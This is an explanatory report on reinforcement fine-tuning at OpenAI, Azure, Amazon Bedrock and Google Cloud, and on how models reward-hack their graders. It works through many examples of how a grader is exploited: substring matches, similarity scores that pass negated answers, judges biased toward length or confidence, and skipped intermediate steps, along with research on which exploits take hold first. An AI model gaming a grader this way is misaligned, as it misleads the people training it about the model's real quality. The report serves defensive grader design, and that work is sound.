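# What OpenAI, Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google tell customers about reward hacking in reinforcement fine-tuning

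## How hosted reinforcement fine-tuning works and how a grader gets exploited

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains an existing language model further by scoring its answers with a program and making higher-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct answer for every example, which the model learns to reproduce. RFT needs only a way to score answers, so it suits tasks where many answers are acceptable, or where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. OpenAI, Microsoft (through Azure), Amazon (through Bedrock) and Google (through Google Cloud) sell RFT as a hosted service, in which the customer supplies prompts and a scoring program, and the provider keeps the model and runs the training. OpenAI and Microsoft call the scoring program a grader, while Amazon and Google call it a reward function. The number it returns is the reward.

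The grader is an imperfect stand-in for the customer's judgement. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highly. If that includes some bad answers, the reported reward climbs while the model's answers get no better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### One training step

OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, summarizes the cycle as "sample, grade, update". Amazon's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describe essentially the same cycle.

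Each training step starts with prompts from a file the customer writes, which also includes whatever the grader needs to check an answer. In an example from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the prompt asks the model to replace the question marks in "1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100" with arithmetic signs, and a separate field holds a solution. The customer also supplies a validation file, which the provider's platform uses only to measure progress. The platform cycles through the training file in batches. Customers can set the batch size, which ranges from 16 to 512 on Bedrock, according to AWS's *RFTHyperParameters*.

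For each prompt, the model then writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each answer, together with any reasoning and tool calls, is a rollout. The provider runs the sampling, and the customer chooses how much to do. AWS accepts between 2 and 16 answers per prompt. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, as it stood in November 2026, uses 16. Microsoft instead offers a multiplier on the computing power used for exploration, and OpenAI lists a setting of the same name.

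The training update can strengthen only answers that the model has sampled. This is why OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through RFT. For the same reason, a flaw in the grader has no effect on training until a sampled answer triggers it.

Next the grader scores every answer, the step where customers have the most control. They write the scoring rule, and the provider supplies the forms it can take and, in some cases, the place where it runs. On Azure, the customer's Python code runs in a restricted environment with no network access and a two-minute limit. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for tuning jobs, describes two options, a sandbox without internet access and a service that the customer fully controls on Cloud Run, Google's platform for running customers' programs. On Bedrock, the grader is a Lambda function, a small program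 that AWS runs on demand. Customers can also choose a language model as judge in the Bedrock console, which converts the choice into a Lambda function, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*.

Each type of grader takes the answer and the customer's reference data and returns a number. Customers can combine several graders into one reward, using an arithmetic formula on Azure or a weighted average at Google. As the four companies describe the training loop, this reward is the only information about an answer's quality that the model update uses.

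Finally, the provider updates the model's weights. The provider controls the algorithm, and the customer can adjust only a few of its settings, mainly the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model. The platform then repeats the process with the next batch until the training data run out or the customer stops the job.

### From scores to new weights

OpenAI describes its updates as policy-gradient updates, and Google Cloud uses nearly the same term. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. For any answer the model has sampled, the training software can calculate which small change to each weight would make that answer more probable. A policy-gradient update applies those changes in proportion to the answer's score, or in reverse if the score is bad. The software needs only the score from the grader, so a customer can use almost any program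 as the grader. For the same reason, the update treats deserved and undeserved high scores alike.

"Well" and "badly" need a point of comparison. AWS names the method that Bedrock uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate what score to expect. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $r$ stands for the rewards of the whole group, the answer's advantage is

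$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one answer passes, its advantage is about +2.5, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.35. If six pass, each pass gets +0.54 and each failure −1.6. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. That fits AWS's advice to start with supervised fine-tuning where rewards are consistently 0%, and to question the need for RFT where they exceed 95%.

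GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group, so if seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the grader wrongly accepts one nonsensical answer, that answer gets the +2.5 advantage. In the standard version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage, so faulty reasoning becomes more likely along with the result that followed it. *DeepSeekMath* caps how much an update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalises drifting away from a reference model. These limits can slow the move towards an exploit, but neither distinguishes an exploit from real progress.

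### Reward hacking, overfitting and lucky guesses

Researchers usually define reward hacking by comparing the true reward, which is the quality the customer wants, with the proxy reward, which is what the grader measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the proxy minus the true reward the reward gap, and identifies reward hacking with cases where the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward. Every grader makes some mistakes before training starts, so the useful definition for an RFT customer covers only the gap that opens during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, accordingly count exploitation only as a rise above the level before training.

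*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the trained model does worse on the true reward than the model it started from. The two definitions classify a common case differently, in which the model has improved a little while its reward has improved a lot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as normal for real improvement and exploitation of grader errors to grow together. Its exploitation rate is zero when a panel of stronger graders confirms every newly earned credit, and one when the panel unanimously rejects every one. A customer who asks only whether the new model beats the old one will miss this mixed case and overestimate how much the training improved the model.

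Even a careful customer should not expect to write a practical grader that is safe against every model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the true one. It proves that, across all possible policies, two reward functions that differ in substance meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. A fine-tuning job explores only policies near its starting model, so the theorem does not predict that any given job will go wrong.

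Overfitting is a different problem from reward hacking. An overfitted model does well on the training prompts and poorly on new ones, and AWS describes the sign of this as training reward rising while validation reward falls. A reward-hacking model can do well on both, because the same grader scores the training and validation files and a trick that works on one prompt often works on the next. A high validation reward is therefore evidence against overfitting but very weak evidence against reward hacking. Microsoft, however, treats a significant divergence between the reward metrics as a sign of possible reward hacking.

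A lucky guess is a right answer that follows from wrong reasoning. The grader scores the answer correctly, but the training update strengthens the bad reasoning too. With four options and 16 answers per prompt, blind guessing gets four right on average, and all 16 are wrong only about 1% of the time. OpenAI asks customers to make tasks "guess-proof", for instance by splitting classes into subclasses or turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. Luck varies from prompt to prompt, so it mostly adds noise. But if 80% of the reference answers are "yes", the model can score well by always answering "yes", which is a reward hack. It will also score well on the validation file if that file has the same imbalance.

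### Bad answers that score well

The simplest graders check for matching text. In an example from Google Cloud, the reference answer is "Yes" and the rule passes any response that contains that word, so "Yes, no or perhaps, depending on the reading" earns full marks. Requiring the final answer to match exactly prevents this, but models can still exploit the grader in other ways. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that answer medical multiple-choice questions without detailed reasoning, or put the reasoning outside the part of the output meant for it, because the reward depends on the answer in its marked place.

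A similarity score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Azure offers several such measures, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words or runs of words. If the reference is "The supplier may not terminate the contract without notice", an answer that drops "not" means the opposite but still shares eight of the nine words. It scores 0.94 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version (using the usual balance of precision and recall). A correct paraphrase in different words would score far lower, so if both answers were in the same group, GRPO would push the model away from the paraphrase.

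Code tests look more rigorous because they check a property by calculation, but they can also reward wrong answers. For Microsoft's puzzle with the digits 1 to 9, a customer might write a few lines of Python that evaluate the submitted expression and award 1 if it equals 100. The answers "99 + 1" and "100" would both pass. To prevent this, the customer has to realize beforehand that the code must also check that the digits appear in order and that the model has changed only the signs.

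A model grader uses another language model to score the answer. This lets a customer grade explanations, tone or faithfulness to a document, but the model's errors are hard to list in advance. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes training runs in which the reward came from a checker that relied partly on a model judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in the text it submitted, and the judge passed wrong outputs. Adding a general style check solved the problem in follow-up experiments.

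### How an exploit takes hold

Lyu and colleagues worked out which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. Under GRPO, the model must produce the flawed pattern and the judge must accept it. They multiply the number of answers per step by the share that show the pattern and by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it, and call the product exposure. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step. Each of these rewards makes the pattern slightly more common, so the next step produces more of them.

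They tested the idea on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and judges that in some cases accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was it also the pattern the judge accepted most often. Exploitation appeared only on hard prompts, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these prompts, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt.

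The experiment is better evidence of which flaw a model exploits first than of how often an ordinary job will run into one. The unaltered model produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning beforehand. In control runs without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. They also trained without GRPO's penalty for drift. With a customer's own model and grader, an exploitable pattern could be rare or common before training, and a format that the model already favours and the judge scores highly would be common from the start.

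### Where a safeguard can sit

Customers can act against reward hacking at four points. One is the design of the grader, where a stricter rule lets fewer bad answers pass. AWS asks customers to keep scores "normalized and non-exploitable", and Microsoft (2026) announced a guide in April that covers grader design. Another is a check before training, when customers can run the grader on real answers and on deliberately bad ones while mistakes are still cheap to fix. Microsoft announced on its community blog that Azure has interfaces for validating a grader's configuration and for running it on model outputs.

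Monitoring happens during training, when unforeseen exploits first appear in the model's answers. Microsoft shows customers the prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from that point in the job. Evaluation before release can measure the reward gap directly if it uses something other than the training grader, such as blind scoring by experts. OpenAI tells customers to inspect the model's behaviour on a representative set of prompts before they deploy it, because a model that has learned to hack the grader can produce high scores "without actually being correct".

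## The four services and what each has published

All four services have product pages for RFT, but in December 2026 a company new to RFT can probably start a job only on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, and the only model it offered for RFT has already reached its shutdown date. Azure has two trainable models, one reserved for existing customers under Microsoft's published schedule and the other available by invitation. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud list trainable models without a comparable restriction.

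### OpenAI

OpenAI announced an alpha programme for RFT in December 2024 and opened the service to verified organisations in May 2025, announcing this in the notice *Fine-tuning updates*. Customers could then fine-tune o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In June 2026, o4-mini was still the only model for which OpenAI offered RFT.

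OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026, gives the dates of the two decisions that then ended the service. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions would shut down on 23 October. On 7 May it began to close self-serve fine-tuning altogether, and organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day. On 2 July organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost access. Everyone else can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

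The January date is misleading for RFT customers because the only model that worked with RFT was due to shut down 75 days earlier. OpenAI's email to developers, which a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, promised that active customers could keep running training jobs until January, but that holds only for other kinds of fine-tuning.

No single OpenAI announcement settles whether RFT jobs can still run, but its other pages clearly suggest they cannot. In the version of 18 November 2026, OpenAI no longer lists o4-mini among the models that remain available until a scheduled shutdown date. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows no other model added for RFT between late May and 5 November 2026. Customers who can still create supervised fine-tuning jobs therefore almost certainly have no model left for RFT. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity to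 keep using a model after its shutdown, but the offer does not mention training.

Customers who had already finished an RFT job were also affected, because fine-tuned models follow the shutdown schedule of their base model. Models trained from o4-mini were therefore due to shut down on the same day. OpenAI's suggested replacement was GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer general model without the customer's training. OpenAI's guide tells customers to inspect a trained model's answers in its Evals platform, which OpenAI also scheduled to become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November.

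### Azure

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, and sets its own retirement dates for them. Its first RFT offering used o1-mini, an older reasoning model, and was available in two regions, at first only through code. *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* (May 2025) described RFT for o4-mini as "coming soon", and Microsoft later opened it in East US2 and Sweden Central. In April 2026 Microsoft extended o4-mini training to 13 regions, at lower prices per token than its standard training.

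GPT-5 is the other trainable model, and Microsoft's documents were briefly inconsistent about its status. In a May 2026 version of its reference page, Microsoft listed GPT-5 as a private preview, but on 30 May it announced "gated GA" on its developer blog. GA stands for general availability, which normally means that any customer can use a product. By June, Microsoft had updated the reference page to label GPT-5 as GA, with a footnote that access is by invitation only.

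Some customers can keep training models on Azure after OpenAI has retired them. According to Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, the ordinary o4-mini model retires on 16 October 2026, a week before OpenAI's shutdown date. Existing customers can continue training it until at least 16 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 16 October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the ordinary model retires. The schedule doesn't define "existing customer", so an organisation that has fine-tuned other models on Azure but never o4-mini should ask Microsoft before planning a job.

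GPT-5 has no separate fine-tuning entry in that schedule. Under Microsoft's general rule, training stays available at least until the base model retires, which for GPT-5 is 6 February 2027. OpenAI retires its own version on 11 December 2026.

In April and May 2026 Microsoft listed five language models that customers could use as graders: GPT-4o, o3-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1. The same schedule retires all five between 2 August and 14 October 2026, well before o4-mini training ends. Microsoft runs these graders without requiring the customer to deploy them, so it may keep them available for longer. But a customer planning a job for 2027 should find out which ones remain, because a replacement will make different mistakes, which checks on the old grader will not reveal.

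### Amazon Bedrock

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) dates the launch to 3 December 2025, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite as the only model. In February 2026 AWS added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. In August 2026 AWS listed Nova only in Northern Virginia and the open-weight models only in Oregon. An OpenAI customer who has lost RFT for o4-mini can therefore still train an OpenAI model on Bedrock, but would have to start again with a different model.

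AWS presents the service as suitable for developers without "deep machine learning expertise", who are also the least likely to have heard of reward hacking. AWS promises average accuracy gains of 66% over base models in its launch notice, but uses the looser wording "up to 66% on average" in its user guide. Neither page gives the tasks or the measure behind the figure, so customers cannot tell whether it reflects better answers or only higher scores from the training graders.

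### Google Cloud

Google sells RFT through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. In August 2026 Google listed one trainable model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which customers could tune from one location in the United States or one in Europe. The training data can include images, audio and video as well as text. Customers can also apply RFT to a model they have already tuned with supervised fine-tuning or an earlier round of RFT.

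Google's overview page gives no launch date and shows only that the service existed by August 2026. Google's quickstart still had a sample job in November 2026, which suggests that the service remained open. Customers can reach RFT only through v1beta1, the beta version of Google's programming interface. Google may change a beta interface more freely than a stable one, so it is worth checking a months-old job configuration against the current reference before reusing it.

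### Where each company puts its advice

OpenAI's documentation is the easiest to follow from a single starting point. Its main guide explains RFT in five steps and links to guides on graders and evals, OpenAI's term for structured tests of a model. It also works through a complete example, in which a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy, and includes the request that starts the job. A separate guide covers use cases and gives more grader examples.

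The guide warns about reward hacking by name under the heading "Evaluate the results", so a customer who follows the steps in order reads this only after designing the grader and starting the job.

OpenAI's pages remain useful after its own service ends because Azure uses much the same system. Microsoft's text-matching graders, model graders and multigraders (which combine several scores in a formula) have the same names and nearly the same configuration format as OpenAI's. An existing Azure customer who trains o4-mini in early 2027 can apply most of OpenAI's advice on graders, but not its instructions for the Evals platform.

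Microsoft's own advice is harder to find. Its reference page describes every type of grader and its settings but has only one sentence on reward hacking, well down the page in the explanation of the reward metrics. According to a note near the top, the service pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The page ends with links to three example projects, on arithmetic puzzles, medical multiple-choice questions and matching clauses in legal texts.

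Microsoft published much fuller advice on 16 April 2026, including a section titled "Monitor for Reward Hacking". The guide is the third item in a product update on the developer blog, *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning*. It appears under the blog's "reinforcement fine-tuning" tag, but customers who read only the documentation probably won't find it. The May 2026 version of the reference page did not mention the guide or the three GPT-4.1 graders that Microsoft had announced in April. Azure customers should read both, since the blog post is more current on graders and the reference page has the technical limits.

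AWS puts a list of best practices on its main RFT page. The list covers the size of the first dataset, a test of the untrained model, patterns to watch during training and the speed of the reward function. The term "reward hacking" does not appear on the page, and the only failure named there is overfitting. AWS asks customers elsewhere to keep scores "non-exploitable". Guidance on writing a reward function is on a separate page, and the Bedrock console offers ready-made templates.

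Google's documentation consists of an overview, the quickstart, and separate pages on reward functions, hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), datasets and continuous tuning. The overview doesn't warn about reward hacking. The closest it comes is a remark that a "well-designed reward function" can guide a model towards better creative writing. A customer could follow the overview to the quickstart and start a job without learning from either the overview or the sample that a badly designed reward function can make the model's answers worse.

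The table sets out the position in December 2026, based on the most recent documents from each company.

| Service | Launch | Trainable models | Status in December 2026 | Documents with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2025 | o4-mini | Almost certainly closed to RFT since 23 October 2026; all new self-serve fine-tuning jobs end on 6 January 2027 | Main guide, with a warning about reward hacking; guides to graders, evals and use cases |
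| Azure (Microsoft Foundry) | o4-mini announced in May 2025; GPT-5 at "gated GA" in May 2026 | o4-mini, GPT-5 | o4-mini for existing customers only, until at least 16 April 2027; GPT-5 by invitation (schedule and reference page of June 2026) | Reference page, with one sentence on reward hacking; best-practice guide inside an April 2026 blog post; three example projects |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 December 2025 | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Open (list of August 2026) | Main page with best practices but no mention of reward hacking; separate page on reward functions; console templates |
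| Google Cloud (Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) | By August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Open through a beta interface (overview of August 2026, quickstart of November 2026) | Overview without a warning; separate pages on reward functions, hyperparameters, datasets and continuous tuning; quickstart with a sample job |

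## Advice on designing graders

Most of the four companies' advice on graders is about producing a reward the model can learn from, with less on making a grader hard to exploit. OpenAI explains how to deal with lucky guesses and unbalanced data, and Microsoft's blog post of April 2026 lists a few changes that close loopholes. Elsewhere the companies mostly warn about reward hacking without explaining how to prevent it, as in OpenAI's tip to "Make it hard to loophole your grading system".

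### Types of grader

The services offer similar kinds of grader under different names. The comparison below uses OpenAI's *Graders* (August 2026), Microsoft's reference page (May 2026), the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's page on reward functions for Nova models (May 2026) and Google Cloud's technical reference (October 2026).

| Type | OpenAI | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
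| Text match | Equal, not equal, contains | Same as OpenAI | Customer's code; console template for format checks | Exact, partial or pattern match, on the whole answer or one field |
| Text similarity | Fuzzy match, BLEU, GLEU, METEOR, ROUGE | Same as OpenAI | Customer's code | Customer's code |
| Code | Python without network access | Same, plus a remote endpoint in private preview | Lambda function, up to 15 minutes | Python sandbox, or a Cloud Run service |
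| Model judge | Prompt that returns a number | Same as OpenAI | Hosted model with four prompt templates | "Autorater" prompt that returns a number or a fixed verdict |
| Combining scores | Formula with arithmetic, min, max and other functions | Same as OpenAI | Customer's code | Weighted average, or customer's code |

OpenAI suggests a "contains" check for answers "containing or starting with the correct information", but this has the same flaw as Google's "Yes" example, because a model can earn credit by listing every possible answer. Google's reference includes an optional step that extracts part of the answer before scoring, such as the text between two tags, and keeps only the last match if there are several. Requiring an exact match on the extracted text prevents the model from earning credit this way.

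Grader code should also catch its own errors and return the lowest possible score. OpenAI's Python grader gives 0 to any answer that makes the code fail, and its model grader gives 0 when the judge returns something other than a number. This is safe as long as 0 is the lowest score, but if wrong answers get −1, an answer that crashes the grader scores higher than a wrong one. Microsoft also asks for error handling, because too many exceptions make an Azure job fail.

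Google clips every reward to between −1 and 1. Its example of reading a judge's score uses 2.0, which the service would clip to 1. If a customer asks the judge for a score from 1 to 5 and uses that score unchanged as the reward, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing.

### Which advice a customer can act on

The table sorts the main advice by whether it gives the customer something to do. It includes the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*.

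| Advice | Source | What it gives the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Make the score rise gradually as answers improve | OpenAI, August 2026 | An instruction, with the reason |
| Guard against reward hacking | OpenAI, June 2026 | The risk only |
| Balance the labels or up-weight rare cases | OpenAI, August 2026 | An instruction |
| Add classes or ask for short open answers, to limit lucky guesses | OpenAI, June 2026 | An instruction |
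| Write detailed judge prompts and test them on graded answers | OpenAI, August 2026 | An instruction, with a procedure |
| Improve the grader if the reward metrics diverge | Microsoft, May 2026 | The risk, without a method |
| Use the simplest grader that works, and prefer fixed rules | Microsoft, April 2026 | An instruction, with examples |
| Aim for well-distributed rewards | Microsoft, April 2026 | A goal |
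| Give partial credit on several dimensions and require key intermediate steps | Microsoft, April 2026 | An instruction, with brief examples |
| Give the best answer a clearly higher score | AWS, May 2026 | An instruction |
| Check task completion, format, safety and reasonable length | AWS, May 2026 | An instruction, without thresholds |
| Keep scores "normalized and non-exploitable" | AWS, May 2026 | A goal |

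Google is missing from the table because neither its overview nor its technical reference gives design advice. Google's separate page on reward functions is the place to look for it.

Microsoft has more detailed material outside its documentation, in a fine-tuning skill it publishes on GitHub. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an AI coding assistant can load. An undated copy of the skill's front page lists one file on grader design and another on reward hacking. According to SkillsMP, a directory of such packages, the grader-design file covers how to choose a grader type, give partial credit and calibrate thresholds. Azure customers should read both files before writing a grader.

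Microsoft's most specific countermeasure is to require an intermediate step, and its example is a lookup before a write. If an agent has to update a customer's record and the grader checks only the final record, the agent can skip the lookup, guess correctly and still get full marks, and training then makes such guesses more common. If the grader also requires the lookup, the agent is no longer rewarded for skipping it.

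How the grader rewards the step also matters. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) describes training on another Amazon service, where the reward accumulates over all of an agent's steps. If every lookup earned 0.1, ten pointless lookups would earn a full point. Making the lookup a condition for the final reward is safer.

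### Code or a model judge

The companies broadly agree on when to use a model judge. Microsoft recommends fixed rules by default because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and OpenAI recommends a judge "when code falls short". AWS calls the use of rules for objective tasks, such as mathematics and code, Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Rewards, and the use of judges for subjective tasks Reinforcement Learning via AI Feedback. AWS's *RFT* (August 2026), which covers its separate SageMaker AI service, recommends code if the customer can write a function that checks correctness, and a judge if the customer can describe in words what a good answer looks like.

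The providers disagree about tone. AWS lists it among the qualities a judge can score, and OpenAI's main guide includes style among the objectives RFT can serve. Microsoft's April post contradicts itself, first recommending model graders for "tone adherence" and later calling RFT "Not a fit for style or tone". The later advice is the better starting point, because supervised fine-tuning can usually teach a tone from examples and involves no grader for the model to exploit.

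Microsoft also lists deterministic grading, in which the same answer always gets the same score, as a defence against reward hacking. It makes results easier to interpret, because a change in the reward reflects a change in the model. But a fixed rule that wrongly accepts a pattern accepts it every time, whereas an inconsistent judge might accept it in 60% of cases. Under the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues, this makes the fixed rule easier to exploit. In Microsoft's own example of reward hacking, a deterministic grader fails because a tool call with the wrong meaning passes its pattern checks. The security advantage of code is that the customer can read it and look for the flaw.

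### Smooth scores and enough failures

OpenAI advises customers to use a smooth score because a pass/fail score treats a nearly correct answer the same as nonsense. Microsoft, however, tells customers to use a plain text match when the answer is a number or a letter, which produces a pass/fail score. Both can work, because a pass/fail score still gives a training signal when some answers to a prompt pass and others fail.

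Microsoft's skill recommends calibrating the grader so that the untrained model fails 25–50% of the time. Suppose the model writes eight answers per prompt and each has the same chance of failing. At a 25% failure rate, all eight pass on about 10% of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. At 50%, this happens on fewer than 1% of prompts.

Meeting the target may also reduce reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on prompts that the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts, a failure rate of at least 75%. A set of prompts with an average failure rate of 40% can still include some very hard ones, so the customer should check the rate for each prompt. Using easier prompts is a better way to reach the target than lowering the pass mark, which reduces the failure rate only by accepting worse answers.

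On Bedrock, a smooth score has a drawback that AWS's guidelines do not mention. GRPO, the training method that AWS names, takes each answer's difference from the group's average score and divides it by the spread of the group's scores. If seven of eight answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.85, the higher one gets an advantage of +2.5, the same as if it had passed and the other seven had failed. If the answers are equally good and the extra 0.05 came from random variation in the judge's scoring, training strongly reinforces noise. AWS's advice to give the best answer a "clearly higher score" therefore helps only if the ranking is reliable. If a judge cannot reliably distinguish 0.80 from 0.85, a scale with three or four levels is safer than a fine one.

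### OpenAI's compliance grader

The worked example in OpenAI's main guide (June 2026) shows how partial credit can reward wrong answers. The model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with two fields. The label, called "compliant", must be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the explanation gives the reason in a sentence or two. A text match gives the label 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. A model judge, GPT-4o, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against the policy and a reference explanation. The reward is

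$$0.5 \times \text{compliant} + 0.5 \times \text{explanation}$$

A wrong label with an explanation scored 0.75 earns 0.375. The equal weights limit the harm, since a wrong label can earn at most 0.5, which is the minimum for a right label. If the explanation had a weight of 0.7, a wrong label with a perfect explanation would earn 0.7, more than the 0.475 earned by a right label with an explanation scored 0.25.

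OpenAI's formulas also allow multiplication, which gives every answer with a wrong label a reward of 0. The last column below shows a compromise, in which an answer earns a reward only if its label is correct, and the size of the reward depends on the explanation.

| Label | Explanation score | Average | Product | compliant × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
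| Right | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores treats a right label with a worthless explanation like a wrong label, so one mistake by the judge can wipe out the credit for a correct answer. The compromise avoids this.

Both alternatives remove the smooth signal that OpenAI recommends, at least for answers with a wrong label. The reward for those answers stays at 0 even if the explanation's score improves from 0.25 to 0.75. If all the answers to a prompt have the wrong label, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers per prompt, this happens on about 43% of prompts if the starting model gets the label right 10% of the time, and on 0.4% if it is right half the time.

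The average keeps those prompts useful, but it can also reinforce wrong labels. OpenAI does not name its training method, so these figures assume a customer who uses the same formula on Bedrock. Suppose all eight labels are wrong, one explanation scores 0.75 and the other seven score 0.25. The answer with the better explanation gets an advantage of +2.5, so training makes its wrong label more likely along with its good explanation. If one of the other seven answers instead had the right label and an explanation that scored 0.5, the answer with the 0.75 explanation would still have an advantage of about +0.6.

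Reducing the explanation's weight does not help when every label in a group is wrong. GRPO rescales rewards within the group, so a weight of 0.1 produces the same advantages as 0.5. A customer whose starting model often gets the label right should therefore use the compromise formula. If the model rarely does, starting with easier prompts or supervised fine-tuning would be better than rewarding wrong labels. On Google Cloud, the customer has to calculate the formula in a single program, because the built-in way to combine scores is a weighted average.

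The judge in the example also cannot detect a contradiction between the model's label and its explanation, because the judge's prompt contains neither the model's label nor the correct one. An answer with the label "no" and a perfect explanation of why the company complies earns 0.5. Adding the model's label to the judge's prompt, with an instruction to give 0 if the label and explanation conflict, would fix this.

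A multigrader example on Microsoft's reference page averages two scores, the answer's similarity to a reference summary and whether it exactly matches a reference label, but both checks use the whole answer. An answer that consists only of the label earns about 0.5, a perfect summary also earns 0.5, and no answer can do much better unless the label and the summary are the same text. The model would probably learn to give only the label, since that is far easier than reproducing a summary. Microsoft includes the example to show the syntax, but a customer who copies it should have each check read a separate field of the answer.

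### Skewed labels

OpenAI warns that a file dominated by one label "invite[s] the model to guess that label". The sample training and test files in its main guide each have three rows, two labeled "yes" and one labeled "needs review", so a model that always answers "yes" would earn 0.67 on the label in both. OpenAI says these rows are only for illustration and asks for diverse, representative data in a real job.

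The lack of "no" examples would also be a problem in a real job. Answering "no" could never earn a reward, so training would discourage it even where it is correct. With equal numbers of all three labels, always giving the same answer would earn an average of only 0.33.

OpenAI suggests either balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight. On a service that uses GRPO, the customer should balance the data. All the answers to one prompt share the same correct label, so doubling the reward for a rare label doubles every reward difference in that group, and GRPO cancels the increase when it normalizes the rewards. Repeating the rare prompts in the training file works because the model gets more updates from them.

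### What a model judge adds and exposes

A model judge can accept a correct explanation in unfamiliar words or check a summary against its source. AWS provides templates for summarization, instruction following, reasoning and faithfulness to retrieved documents.

A customer who uses a model judge takes on whatever preferences the judge has. Wang and Hao, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a model judge and reliably reproduced reward hacking. They compared the biases by how easily the trained model discovers them and how much it can gain from them. The biases in a customer's judge are unknown, but likely ones are a preference for length or confident claims and a willingness to follow instructions inside the answer.

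**Length.** The judge's prompt in OpenAI's compliance example gives 1.0 to an answer that confirms the company's compliance with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and mentions where to find the documents. The shorter "Yes, Copernicus follows GDPR standards" gets 0.75 because it doesn't mention the documents. Training on this prompt can reward a model for adding policy details to every answer, whether or not the reader needs them. The only advice about length in the table above is AWS's request to check for "reasonable length", which AWS does not define. A customer can set a limit in code, for example by giving 0 to any explanation over 60 words.

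**Confidence.** The same prompt tells the judge to mark down speculation, and "may comply with GDPR but does not provide documentation" gets 0.5. But the claim that the company encrypts data in transit also gets 0.5, although the policy does not mention it. A short confident claim earns 0.75 if the policy supports it and can still earn 0.5 if it doesn't, so the model can score at least as well by sounding certain as by hedging. The comparison is not exact, because the hedged answer also gets a fact wrong. For a security questionnaire, an unsupported assurance should score lower than an admission of doubt. None of the advice in the table mentions the risk of rewarding a confident tone.

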